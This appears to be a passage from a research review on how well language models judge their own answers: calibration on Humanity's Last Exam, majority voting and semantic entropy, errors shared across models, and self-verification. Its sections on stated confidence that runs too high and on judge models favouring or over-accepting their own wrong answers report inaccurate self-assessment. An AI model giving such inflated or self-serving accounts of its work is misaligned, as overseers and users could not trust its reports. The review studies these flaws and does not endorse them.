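*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash could predict the confidence labels that experts had attached to scientific statements, including statements from climate reports. On the climate statements, the model was 6 points too confident without reasoning and 21 points too confident with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. These results are evidence of how well the model matches experts' caution, but they don't show whether it can recognize its own mistakes.

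| Study | What the researchers varied | What they compared confidence with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Ordinary or reasoning model | Whether the answer was right | Reasoning models usually better |
| Yoon and colleagues | Extra reasoning, forced by adding "Wait" | Whether the answer was right | No reliable gain |
| Mei and colleagues | Low, medium or high effort | Whether the answer was right | Better on average, worse on SimpleQA |
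| Mei and colleagues | Low, medium or high effort | Answers wrong at every level | More overconfident |
| *Don't Think Twice!* | Token budget for reasoning | Experts' confidence labels | More overconfident |

Most of the disagreement comes from these differences in design. Yoon and colleagues mainly tested whether models that explore alternatives give more accurate confidence estimates than models that don't, while Mei and colleagues tested what happens when models that already explore alternatives reason for longer. Where the two studies overlap, they largely agree that longer reasoning doesn't reliably help. More reasoning improves calibration when it leads the model to more right answers. A model that never learned a fact can't recover it by reasoning, but the longer argument may still raise its confidence.

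It is still unclear whether more reasoning improves calibration in newer models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a small private test of recent models, found that calibration generally improved with reasoning effort. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), which used prompt instructions to control the amount of reasoning, argues that models learn to inflate their stated confidence as they reason.

Mei and colleagues also had a fresh copy of the model read the chain of thought, search it for flaws and give a new confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini but made Claude more overconfident. The improvements don't prove that the models found real flaws, because asking for flaws could lower confidence in every answer. That would improve an overconfident model's calibration even if it couldn't tell good reasoning from bad.

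### How well calibrated recent models are

The most widely reported figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions that Scale AI built with the Center for AI Safety. Each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The organizers group answers by confidence and compute the calibration error. This is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps extra weight. When they first published the test, models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%.

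Accuracy and calibration have both improved since. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, with an update note from September 2026, the most accurate entry got 54.8% right with a calibration error of 39%. The next got 46.5% right with an error of 20%. The other top-ten entries with a published calibration error had errors between 38% and 57%. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists Scale's February 2026 calibration errors for several well-known models: 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, 49% for GPT-5 Pro and 67% for Kimi K2.5.

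A lower calibration error doesn't necessarily mean that a model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, replaced each model's stated confidence with random numbers from 0 to 100. For o3, the calibration error was 34% with the model's own confidence and 36% with random numbers, not a significant difference. The older o1 had a much higher error with its own confidence (83%) than with random numbers (45%), because it was highly confident in most of its answers. o3 spread its confidence across the scale, but its confidence wasn't clearly higher for right answers.

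A model with 54.8% accuracy that chose its confidence scores at random would have a calibration error of no more than about 30%. The leaderboard's most accurate entry is therefore worse calibrated than random numbers, though it may still give its right answers higher confidence on average than its wrong ones. Mistakes in the answer key also make models look overconfident. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The Center for AI Safety now maintains a corrected version of the test.

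Calibration also changes with the test and the prompt. On grade-school word problems, o3 was 97% accurate but its average confidence was 84%, so it was underconfident. When Han and colleagues also asked it to explain its confidence, it gave no explanation, but its average confidence rose to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24% to 9%.

ConfidenceBench uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the probabilities a model states and the actual outcomes. Lower is better, and a good score requires both calibration and discrimination. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question, despite its error of 46% on Humanity's Last Exam. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Two models beat the human tester. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

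*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models that answer questions as agents and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident even on questions it usually got right. That model gave nearly every answer a confidence of at least 90%. In one version of the test, those answers had an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 83% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence levels and was close to calibrated in that version, but it became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

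### Letting the model pass or delegate

A model may be bad at stating its confidence as a number but still use that confidence well when making decisions. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs* tests this with a "Delegate Game". The model first answers a set of questions alone, to measure its normal accuracy. It then sees how well a teammate did on similar questions, and for each new question it either answers or hands the question to the teammate. The team's goal is to get as many answers right as possible. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should delegate them, so its accuracy on the questions it keeps should be higher than normal.

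Eight of 11 models did this on GPQA, which tests scientific reasoning, but only two did on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall. The researchers had expected the opposite, since people often know at once whether they remember a fact. But GPQA is multiple-choice and SimpleQA asks for short written answers, and this difference in format mattered more than the type of knowledge. When the researchers made a version of each test in the other format, several models that had failed on SimpleQA succeeded once they could see the options, and most models did substantially worse on the science questions without them.

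Even in the short-answer format, most models had a significant positive correlation on all four tests between keeping a question and having answered it correctly before. The highest correlation was only 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect self-knowledge.

Some models made poor use of this information because they set the wrong threshold for answering. Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too rarely. The same pattern appeared when the models had no teammate and could pass instead. On short factual questions, models also tended to change right answers to wrong ones during the game. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than always answering or always delegating would have, and only on two of the tests.

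### Recognizing a hard question

Models could get some of these results by recognizing hard questions. In the Delegate Game, features such as a question's length helped predict whether a model would answer correctly. When the researchers controlled for some of these features, several models' decisions still correlated with the models' own earlier results on all four tests, but other clues may have remained.

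A model produces P(IK) before it has written an argument, so the score can't come from checking one. It could still reflect what that particular model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training text. On 650 trivia questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On 826 questions that only B got right, B's average was 48% and A's was 41%. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, the two models should have given similar scores to the same questions. The gaps of 5 and 7 points show that the models had some knowledge of their own abilities, but not much.

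The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's success. Model B predicted its own results better than model A predicted them, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.85. The two models predicted model A's results equally well.

A model that states its confidence after reasoning could draw on more information than one that states it beforehand, because it has an argument to inspect. The editing experiment by Yoon and colleagues shows that the detours in a chain of thought help a model separate right answers from wrong ones. But repeated backtracking is also visible evidence that the question is hard. Deleting the detours removes both this evidence and any real checking, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped.

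Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would rule out question difficulty as an explanation for a good AUROC, but it requires sampling more than one answer per question.

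## Experiments that sample many answers and measure agreement

A single answer doesn't show how likely the model was to give a different one. Researchers can estimate this by asking the same question many times and measuring how much the answers vary. The method doesn't require an answer key, outside information or asking the model how confident it is.

### Taking the most common answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They sampled up to 40 chains of thought from a model for each question and kept the most common final answer, ignoring the rest of each chain.

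In one test question, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find how far he travelled between the stops. When Google's PaLM-540B chose the most likely token at every step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the right answer, 25, using different calculations. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, while the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20.

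Wang and colleagues expected agreement to track correctness because correct solutions to a problem all lead to the same answer, while mistakes usually lead to different ones. Their results fit this expectation. Choosing the most common answer from 40 samples per question raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%, with the first five or ten samples typically bringing most of the gain. Accuracy on this kind of problem was also higher when a larger share of samples agreed on the most common answer, so the researchers proposed using low agreement as a warning.

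The gain from voting is also evidence that agreement does more than identify hard questions, since a measure of difficulty alone couldn't help choose between 25 and 40. How often an answer comes up also provides information that the token probabilities of the individual chains don't. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the average probability of the tokens in its chain, accuracy was 74.1%, almost the same as with equal votes. The model gave its right and wrong chains similar probabilities.

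Voting can't find an answer that the model never produces. UL2, an older model with 20 billion parameters, scored 0% at joining the last letters of four words, with or without voting. Some newer methods try to get around this limit. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses separately trained models to steer each chain of reasoning toward a right answer as the generator writes it, and then takes a vote.

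### Grouping answers by meaning

It is easy to count how many samples give the answer 25, but sentences are harder to compare because different wordings can have the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris". In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) grouped answers by meaning before measuring how much they varied.

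Their method has three steps. The model first answers the question ten times at temperature 1. Another language model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, the researchers compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. In the simplest version, if p is the share of samples in a group, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

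where the sum runs over all the groups.

For example, one question in the paper asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The right answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model may instead name a different mutant, KRAS G12D. Suppose that seven of ten samples name G12C in various wordings, two name G12D and one names an unrelated protein. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, and about 2.30 if each meant something different. An entropy computed from the exact wording could be close to 2.30 in both cases.

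Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five question sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and simple mathematics. They used semantic entropy to predict whether a separate answer, sampled at low temperature, was right. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on wording and 0.70 for P(True), even with up to 20 marked examples in the P(True) prompt.

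The grouping step can introduce mistakes. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in separate groups, so it wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They say the method doesn't address answers that are consistently wrong, for instance because the model learned a common misconception in training.

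### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common those consistent errors are. They took the model's answer at temperature 0, then sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as it, and as an inconsistent error otherwise. This test is strict, because a model that gives a certain wrong answer 95% of the time has only a 46% chance of repeating it in all 15 samples.

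They applied the test to nine models, five from the Qwen2.5 family with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four from the Llama 3 family with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors, which resampling can't reveal, therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

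Tan and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ. They trained the probe on questions from the same set.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
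| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across four models and both sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

The failure of semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. If the model repeated an error in 15 samples, ten new samples will nearly always have an entropy of 0. A right answer can then at best tie with the error, which counts as half a win, and it loses if its own samples vary at all. The other methods' declines are more informative, particularly those for P(True) and the probe, which don't use repeated samples. When the model is consistently wrong, its own judgment of the answer and its internal activations also carry less information about the error.

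Tan and colleagues suggest that widespread misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training may cause self-consistent errors, but they did not establish the cause. Their largest model had 72 billion parameters and all the questions tested factual knowledge, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in today's strongest models or applies to long mathematical reasoning.

### How a wrong answer wins the vote

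Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, studied how much a model's samples agree when the answer with the most votes is wrong, and where that agreement comes from. They used published data from GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, mini and nano. Each run consisted of 50 answers to one question, either from GPQA, which is multiple-choice, or from the AIME mathematics competition, which requires a number. Their figures imply that when GPT-4.1's winning answer on GPQA was wrong, it had about 87% of the votes on average.

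To explain this agreement, the researchers simulated votes under three sets of assumptions. The first simulation kept the model's accuracy on each question but spread its wrong votes evenly over the wrong options. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, wrong answers that won in this simulation averaged a little under 40% of the votes, less than half the share that winning wrong answers received from the real model.

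In the second simulation, each question had its own popular wrong answers. The researchers estimated how popular these were from other runs of the same question, so that no run was used to predict itself, and still drew every vote independently. When a wrong answer won the vote, agreement now averaged about 79%. Across the GPT-4.1 models, this simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME.

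Most of the agreement on wrong answers therefore reflects how often the model picks its most common answer. If a model picks one wrong option 60% of the time, that option will win a large vote with about 60% agreement, even though the samples are independent. The simulation doesn't explain why the model picks that option so often.

The third simulation let the popular wrong answers differ between runs of the same question. On AIME, it produced 1.4 to 2.1 times as much agreement as the real data. Variation between runs could therefore explain the agreement that the second simulation did not reproduce, but the third simulation produced too much agreement to fit the data well.

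The way the data were collected offers a likely reason for such variation. The GPT-4.1 answers came from 53 people on a graduate course, each of whom wrote their own prompts. Zhang and colleagues also collected new data from five open models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, using the same settings throughout and four runs of 32 votes per question. Here the second simulation reproduced all the agreement, on both GPQA and AIME. (It slightly overshot because the researchers had to estimate each question's preferences from only three other runs.)

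The models and the way of collecting answers changed at the same time, so Zhang and colleagues can't tell which change removed the extra dependence. But samples drawn separately from one fixed prompt should be independent, so the second simulation ought to fit such data. Differences between the students' prompts are the simplest explanation for the rest of the agreement in the GPT-4.1 data.

Majority voting lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong, as the theory of voting predicts. On a group of hard GPQA questions, single answers from GPT-4.1-nano were right about 13% of the time, and majority voting was 9 percentage points less accurate.

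### Votes from different models

When one model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, another model may not make the same error. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. To use this difference, they had a second model read the first model's answer and trained a probe on the second model's activations. Combining this probe with one trained on the first model's activations raised the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ from 0.79 to 0.87.

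Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested votes across models more directly. Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved every problem once without seeing the others' work. Liu compared this jury with self-consistency, which resamples one model. Both methods chose from a fixed pool of 12 solutions that Qwen3-235B had written. Self-consistency picked the most common answer in the pool, while the jury picked the answer in the pool that the most jury members had reached.

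On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, self-consistency got 37% right and the jury got 57%, the best possible score from that pool. On a larger set of 674 olympiad problems, self-consistency got 65% and the jury got 73%. On GPQA, the jury's lead was less than 3 points and not statistically significant.

In these comparisons, the jury had independent opinions, but it also included models that may have been better than Qwen. When all four models voted directly on AIME 2024, they got 70% right, and removing either Qwen or DeepSeek raised this to 77%. To separate the two effects, Liu compared panels of different models with panels that resampled each of those models, so that average ability was equal. The mixed panels were still 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 and GPQA the difference ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6. Since 12.5 points on AIME 2024 is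 about four problems, the benefit of diversity itself is much less certain than the headline results suggest.

Liu also measured how strongly errors correlated across questions. The average correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models from the Qwen family, and 0.47 between models from different developers. By the formula for effective votes, four votes from one model count as about 1.3 independent votes, and four from models by different developers count as about 1.7.

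Agreement among one model's answers was a better guide to which answers to trust than agreement across models. Its AUROC on AIME 2024 was 0.10 to 0.13 higher, although the mixed panel chose the right answer more often. A system could therefore use different models to choose an answer and resample one of them to help judge whether to trust it.

### How often different models share an error

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports more pessimistic results. Its nine models came from seven developers, and each judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The models agreed unanimously on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the votes had been independent, the error rate would have been about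 0.02%.

Choosing models from different developers helped little. The average error correlation was 0.39 between models from different developers and about 0.05 higher between models from the same developer. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Having the models write a chain of thought raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46, and the panel became less accurate.

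At first, this seems to contradict the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things:

| Study | Kind of answer | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Short free text | Self-consistent errors of one model that a second model also made in every sample | 9.6% |
| Liu | GPQA science answers | Wrong answers among those that all four models gave | 6 of about 26 |
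| *Nine Judges* | One of three labels | Wrong labels among those that all nine models gave | 29 of 319 |

Tan and colleagues counted an error as shared only if Llama gave the same wrong answer as Qwen in all 15 samples, which is a very strict definition. Llama was also five times larger than Qwen, so it could probably answer many of the questions that Qwen got wrong. The 9.6% figure covers only one pair of models, in one direction, and doesn't show that the other 90% of errors were independent. Two models with unrelated errors would rarely give the same wrong free-text answer at all, let alone in every sample, so even 9.6% suggests that Llama and Qwen had learned some of the same misconceptions.

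The judges had only three labels to choose from, so two models that were both wrong had to pick from the same two wrong labels and would often match by chance. The items were also unusually ambiguous, since the sample deliberately included many on which the human annotators disagreed. But ambiguity isn't the whole explanation, because the nine models still provided only about 2.7 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which compared more than 350 models and found that on some benchmarks, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

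Liu's results depended heavily on the task, even with the same four models. On MATH-500, which consists of competition problems, the models agreed unanimously on 85% of problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA they agreed unanimously on only about 26 of 198 questions, and six of those answers were marked wrong. Liu checked the six and found that the automatic grader had failed to recognize two right answers. In each of the other four, the models had all made the same assumption. For example, all four models set up a problem about a particle accelerator in the same way and answered 2,500 revolutions, while the answer key had 3,536.

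The GPQA scores in this study may be unreliable. Qwen3-235B got only 33% right even with voting, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 40% for single answers from a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. Problems with the answer format or the grading may have affected more than the two cases Liu found.

The studies agree more than their titles suggest. Errors were at least as correlated between developers in Liu's panel (0.47) as in the panel of judges (0.39). Liu's mixed panels did well on mathematics because a problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that fail on the same problem usually give different answers. When a question has few options or the models share a misconception, models that fail on the same question more often give the same wrong answer.

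### What agreement measures

Agreement measures how stable an answer is, not whether it is correct, so its value as evidence depends on the model and the task. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the AUROC of agreement ranged from 0.61 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA to 0.85 for GPT-4.1-mini on AIME. In about half of its GPQA runs, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer all 50 times. Only 59% of these answers were right, compared with 47% of its single answers overall.

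A unanimous vote also doesn't guarantee the same answer when something other than the random draw changes. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of runs in which GPT-4.1-mini had answered the same question 50 times for different batches of the data. On GPQA, the two runs had different winning answers for 40% of questions. Even when at least 98% of the votes in one run agreed, the other run had a different winning answer 17% of the time. Different people had written the prompts, so differences in wording probably caused some of these changes.

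Resampling tests whether an answer depends on the random draw, rewording the prompt tests whether it depends on how the problem is described, and asking another model tests whether it depends on the first model's training. An answer that stays the same in all three tests is more likely to be right, unless the prompts and the models lead to the same mistake.

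## Experiments that ask the model to mark its own answers

In self-verification, a model judges one finished answer, whereas resampling tests whether it would give the same answer again. Researchers can't derive the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers the model marks as correct, from theory, but they can measure it by giving the model answers they have already marked themselves. The most useful experiments also include wrong answers from other models, so that researchers can tell whether the model accepts errors in general or mainly its own.

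### Early tests on puzzles and plans

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 solve three kinds of puzzle and check its own solutions. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Blocksworld asks for a plan to restack a set of blocks, and a "mystery" version disguises the names of the objects and actions. Whenever GPT-4 rejected a solution, it was given its own criticism and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers also ran this loop with a program that judged every solution correctly and told GPT-4 when a solution was wrong, without saying why.

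The table shows how many of 100 problems GPT-4 solved in each case.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as checker | Program as checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 |

On graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings, so the self-checking loop discarded good solutions and often ended on worse ones. Its verdicts were right 72% of the time, less than the 76% it would have scored by rejecting every colouring. Checking a colouring only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of each connection, but GPT-4's criticisms referred to connections that didn't exist. On Blocksworld, where self-checking helped, it rejected only 15% of valid plans and accepted 19% of invalid ones.

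Later studies have mostly found the opposite mistake, with models accepting too many wrong answers.

### Checking itself, a relative or an unrelated model

Lu and colleagues studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems. Their main results come from 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Each model solved the problems, then judged its own answers, those of other models in its family and those of models in other families. It wrote a chain of thought before each judgment.

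Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Better solvers did not gain more from checking their own answers. Compared with weaker solvers, they accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but a slightly smaller share from other families. Better solvers still tended to give more accurate verdicts, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

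The researchers measured how alike two models' solutions were by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. They compared 132 pairs of different models, drawn from the three smallest in each family. Verifiers accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. For pairs from different families, verifier gain also fell significantly as similarity rose.

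These comparisons show where verification helps more clearly than why it helps. When a strong model checks answers from other model families, many come from weaker solvers, which have more room to improve and may make more obvious errors. When it checks its own answers, all the errors come from a strong solver. The similarity measure also mixes wording with content, so a verifier might accept a familiar-looking solution because of its style or because the verifier would have made the same mistake.

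### Models that already check while they solve

Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why strong models gain so little from checking themselves: they may have already checked their work while solving, which leaves less for a second check to find. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

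This could also explain the higher false acceptance rate. Suppose a model makes 400 errors in its first drafts and fixes 200 of them before it finishes. It has already missed the other 200 once, so it will probably miss most of them again in a similar check, even if it has not become more lenient. It has not yet checked other models' answers, so it can still catch many of the errors in them.

The effects of reasoning training fit this account. Post-training raised solving accuracy by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. In both families, it also made models accept more of their own wrong answers and reduced the gain from self-verification, while increasing the gain from checking other families' answers. But these results don't prove that the earlier checks were responsible. The phrase count measures how often a model wrote the words of a check, not how often it caught an error,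 and the training changed much else about the models.

### Which answers are easier to check

In Lu and colleagues' tests, verification brought the largest gains on grade-school word problems, competition mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT, a puzzle in which the solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Both puzzles can take a very long time to solve but are quick to check. Gains were smaller on matrix multiplication, where the obvious way to check the product is to multiply again, and on common sense, social science and graduate-level science questions. Even on the tasks easiest to check, models gained little from checking their own answers.

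Lu and colleagues agree with *Mind the Gap* that checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) complicate this in *The Future of Facts*. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognize each fact, and to reject a false version of it, before they could produce the fact themselves. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old facts declined faster than their ability to recognize them.

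The same difference appeared in much larger models. GPT 5.4 gave the right score about half the time when asked about basketball games from around 2013. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted 80% of right ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Assuming its verdicts were independent, if two people disagreed about a score and one was right, it would accept only the right score about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. Extra reasoning effort didn't meaningfully improve recall or overall checking accuracy.

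This seems to conflict with the near-zero gain on factual questions in *Mind the Gap*, but the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers in their tests, whereas in a self-check the model generates them itself, so they are ones it already treats as plausible. Plausibility made a difference in Davidson and colleagues' test on the weekly Billboard song chart, where models rejected a wrong song less often if it had held the same chart position a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten.

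Models can also accept outdated answers for a similar reason. When Davidson and colleagues changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models began to produce the new answer but still accepted the old one. The new training text did not state that the old answer was now wrong.

A model's verdict on its own answer may also add little to the token probabilities it produced with that answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares how well the two predict which answers are right. In some settings, self-verification was much better than the average token probability, especially for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. In others, its performance varied with the model and the wording of the prompt. Much of self-verification's advantage disappeared when the researchers summed the tokens' log-probabilities instead of averaging them, which took no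 second pass.

### Why a wrong answer passes

A model may accept its own wrong answer because it accepts most answers, whoever wrote them, or because it favours its own text. It may also be unable to detect the error because it still lacks whatever it needed to answer correctly. A stricter prompt could make the model less lenient, and hiding who wrote the answer could reduce favouritism, but neither would help a model that can't detect the error.

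VeriMap, the audit in *Verification Mirage*, helps separate these causes. It tests six small open models that take images as well as text. Each model answered questions from five sets about medical images, then judged its own answers in a new session. To compare a model's own errors with those of others, all six then judged the same 20,394 anonymous wrong answers.

After adjusting for how lenient each verifier is and how convincing each model's errors are, all six models had higher odds of accepting their own errors than other models' errors, from 2.32 times higher for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 times higher for MedGemma-1.5-4B. The verifier's leniency and the solver's strength therefore can't explain the whole pattern.

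### Leniency

Leniency still explains much of why wrong answers pass. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers, and their scores imply that they accepted about 81% of their right ones. By the odds formula, acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only 81/71, or about 1.15. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the verifier gain would be about 3 points.

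Phi-4-Multimodal had the lowest false acceptance rate of the six, at 46%, but it often accepted contradictory answers. In 68 yes-or-no cases where it had accepted one answer, the researchers then proposed the opposite answer, and it accepted that too in 63 of them.

### Preference for its own text

A model may rank its own answers first because they are better, not because it is biased. To separate these explanations, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses questions with known answers. Models favoured their own wrong answers particularly on questions they were bad at solving, and writing a long chain of thought before the verdict reduced this. Both findings suggest that some apparent favouritism comes from not knowing the answer.

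*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a control for this. For each question, researchers compare how strongly a judge favours its own wrong answer with how strongly it favours a wrong answer from another model of similar ability. Both answers are to the same hard question, so only the difference counts as self-preference.

VeriMap reports a related test with 1,200 answers, half of them right. After adjustment, the six models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. The 7.1-point difference between these two gaps was statistically significant on average, but only three of the six models showed it clearly.

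More than half of the extra acceptance therefore had nothing to do with the answer being wrong. A model is likely to agree with an answer it has just given, and it might never have reached another model's right answer itself, so the extra acceptance isn't necessarily favouritism.

Experiments that label who produced an answer test more directly whether authorship affects its score. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text, so a judge couldn't recognize its own style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) similarly reports that models rated their own earlier written outputs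 more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models.

Hiding the author's name may not stop a model from favoring its own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them. Revealing which model had written each answer made this effect about 8% smaller. The judges may have been responding to the answers' style or content, which remain when the name is hidden.

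Favouritism doesn't appear in every task. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) asked models to write text that followed simple rules, such as using only capital letters. They collected 85 drafts that broke a rule, along with an edit that fixed each one, and used a program to confirm both the error and the fix. The model that wrote the draft decided whether to accept the edit while still in its original conversation. A model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation.

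The writers rejected 15.3% of the good edits and the outside models rejected 20.4%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to rule out effects below about 13 percentage points. The outside models varied a lot in strictness, which makes the comparison less certain. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the other models tested were much less capable than frontier models, and deciding whether a text breaks a rule about capital letters requires little judgment.

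### Review in a new session

If a model's earlier work biases its review, a new session without the conversation history might help. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. The score, F1, combines the share of planted errors a review found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

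| Review | What the model could see | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| New session | Finished text only | 28.6% |
| Same session, once | Full conversation | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | Finished text and original prompt | 23.8% |
| Same session, twice | Full conversation and first review | 21.7% |

The new session did significantly better than a second review in the old session, but not significantly better than a single review there. An earlier version of the paper had also claimed an advantage over the single review, but Song withdrew that claim after excluding one run whose records could not be traced to the model's output.

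Another weakness of the comparison is that the model wrote its reviews in Korean in the original session and in English in the new ones, which could have affected both their quality and their scoring. Every method found fewer than 30% of the planted errors. Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes a model makes naturally, which are the ones it is most likely to overlook.

### Shared ignorance

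VeriMap's models were more likely to accept their own errors even in new sessions with authorship hidden. To find out why, the researchers had each model answer the question again without seeing its first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the second was the same or compatible with the same error in 79.0% of cases. In a sample of 1,503 wrong answers, the second attempt corrected only about 8%.

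The model isn't shown its earlier answer, so bias towards that answer or its wording can't explain the repeated errors. They must come from how the model processes the image and the question, which is why solving the problem again often reproduces the mistake. These errors are the visual equivalent of the self-consistent errors that resampling misses.

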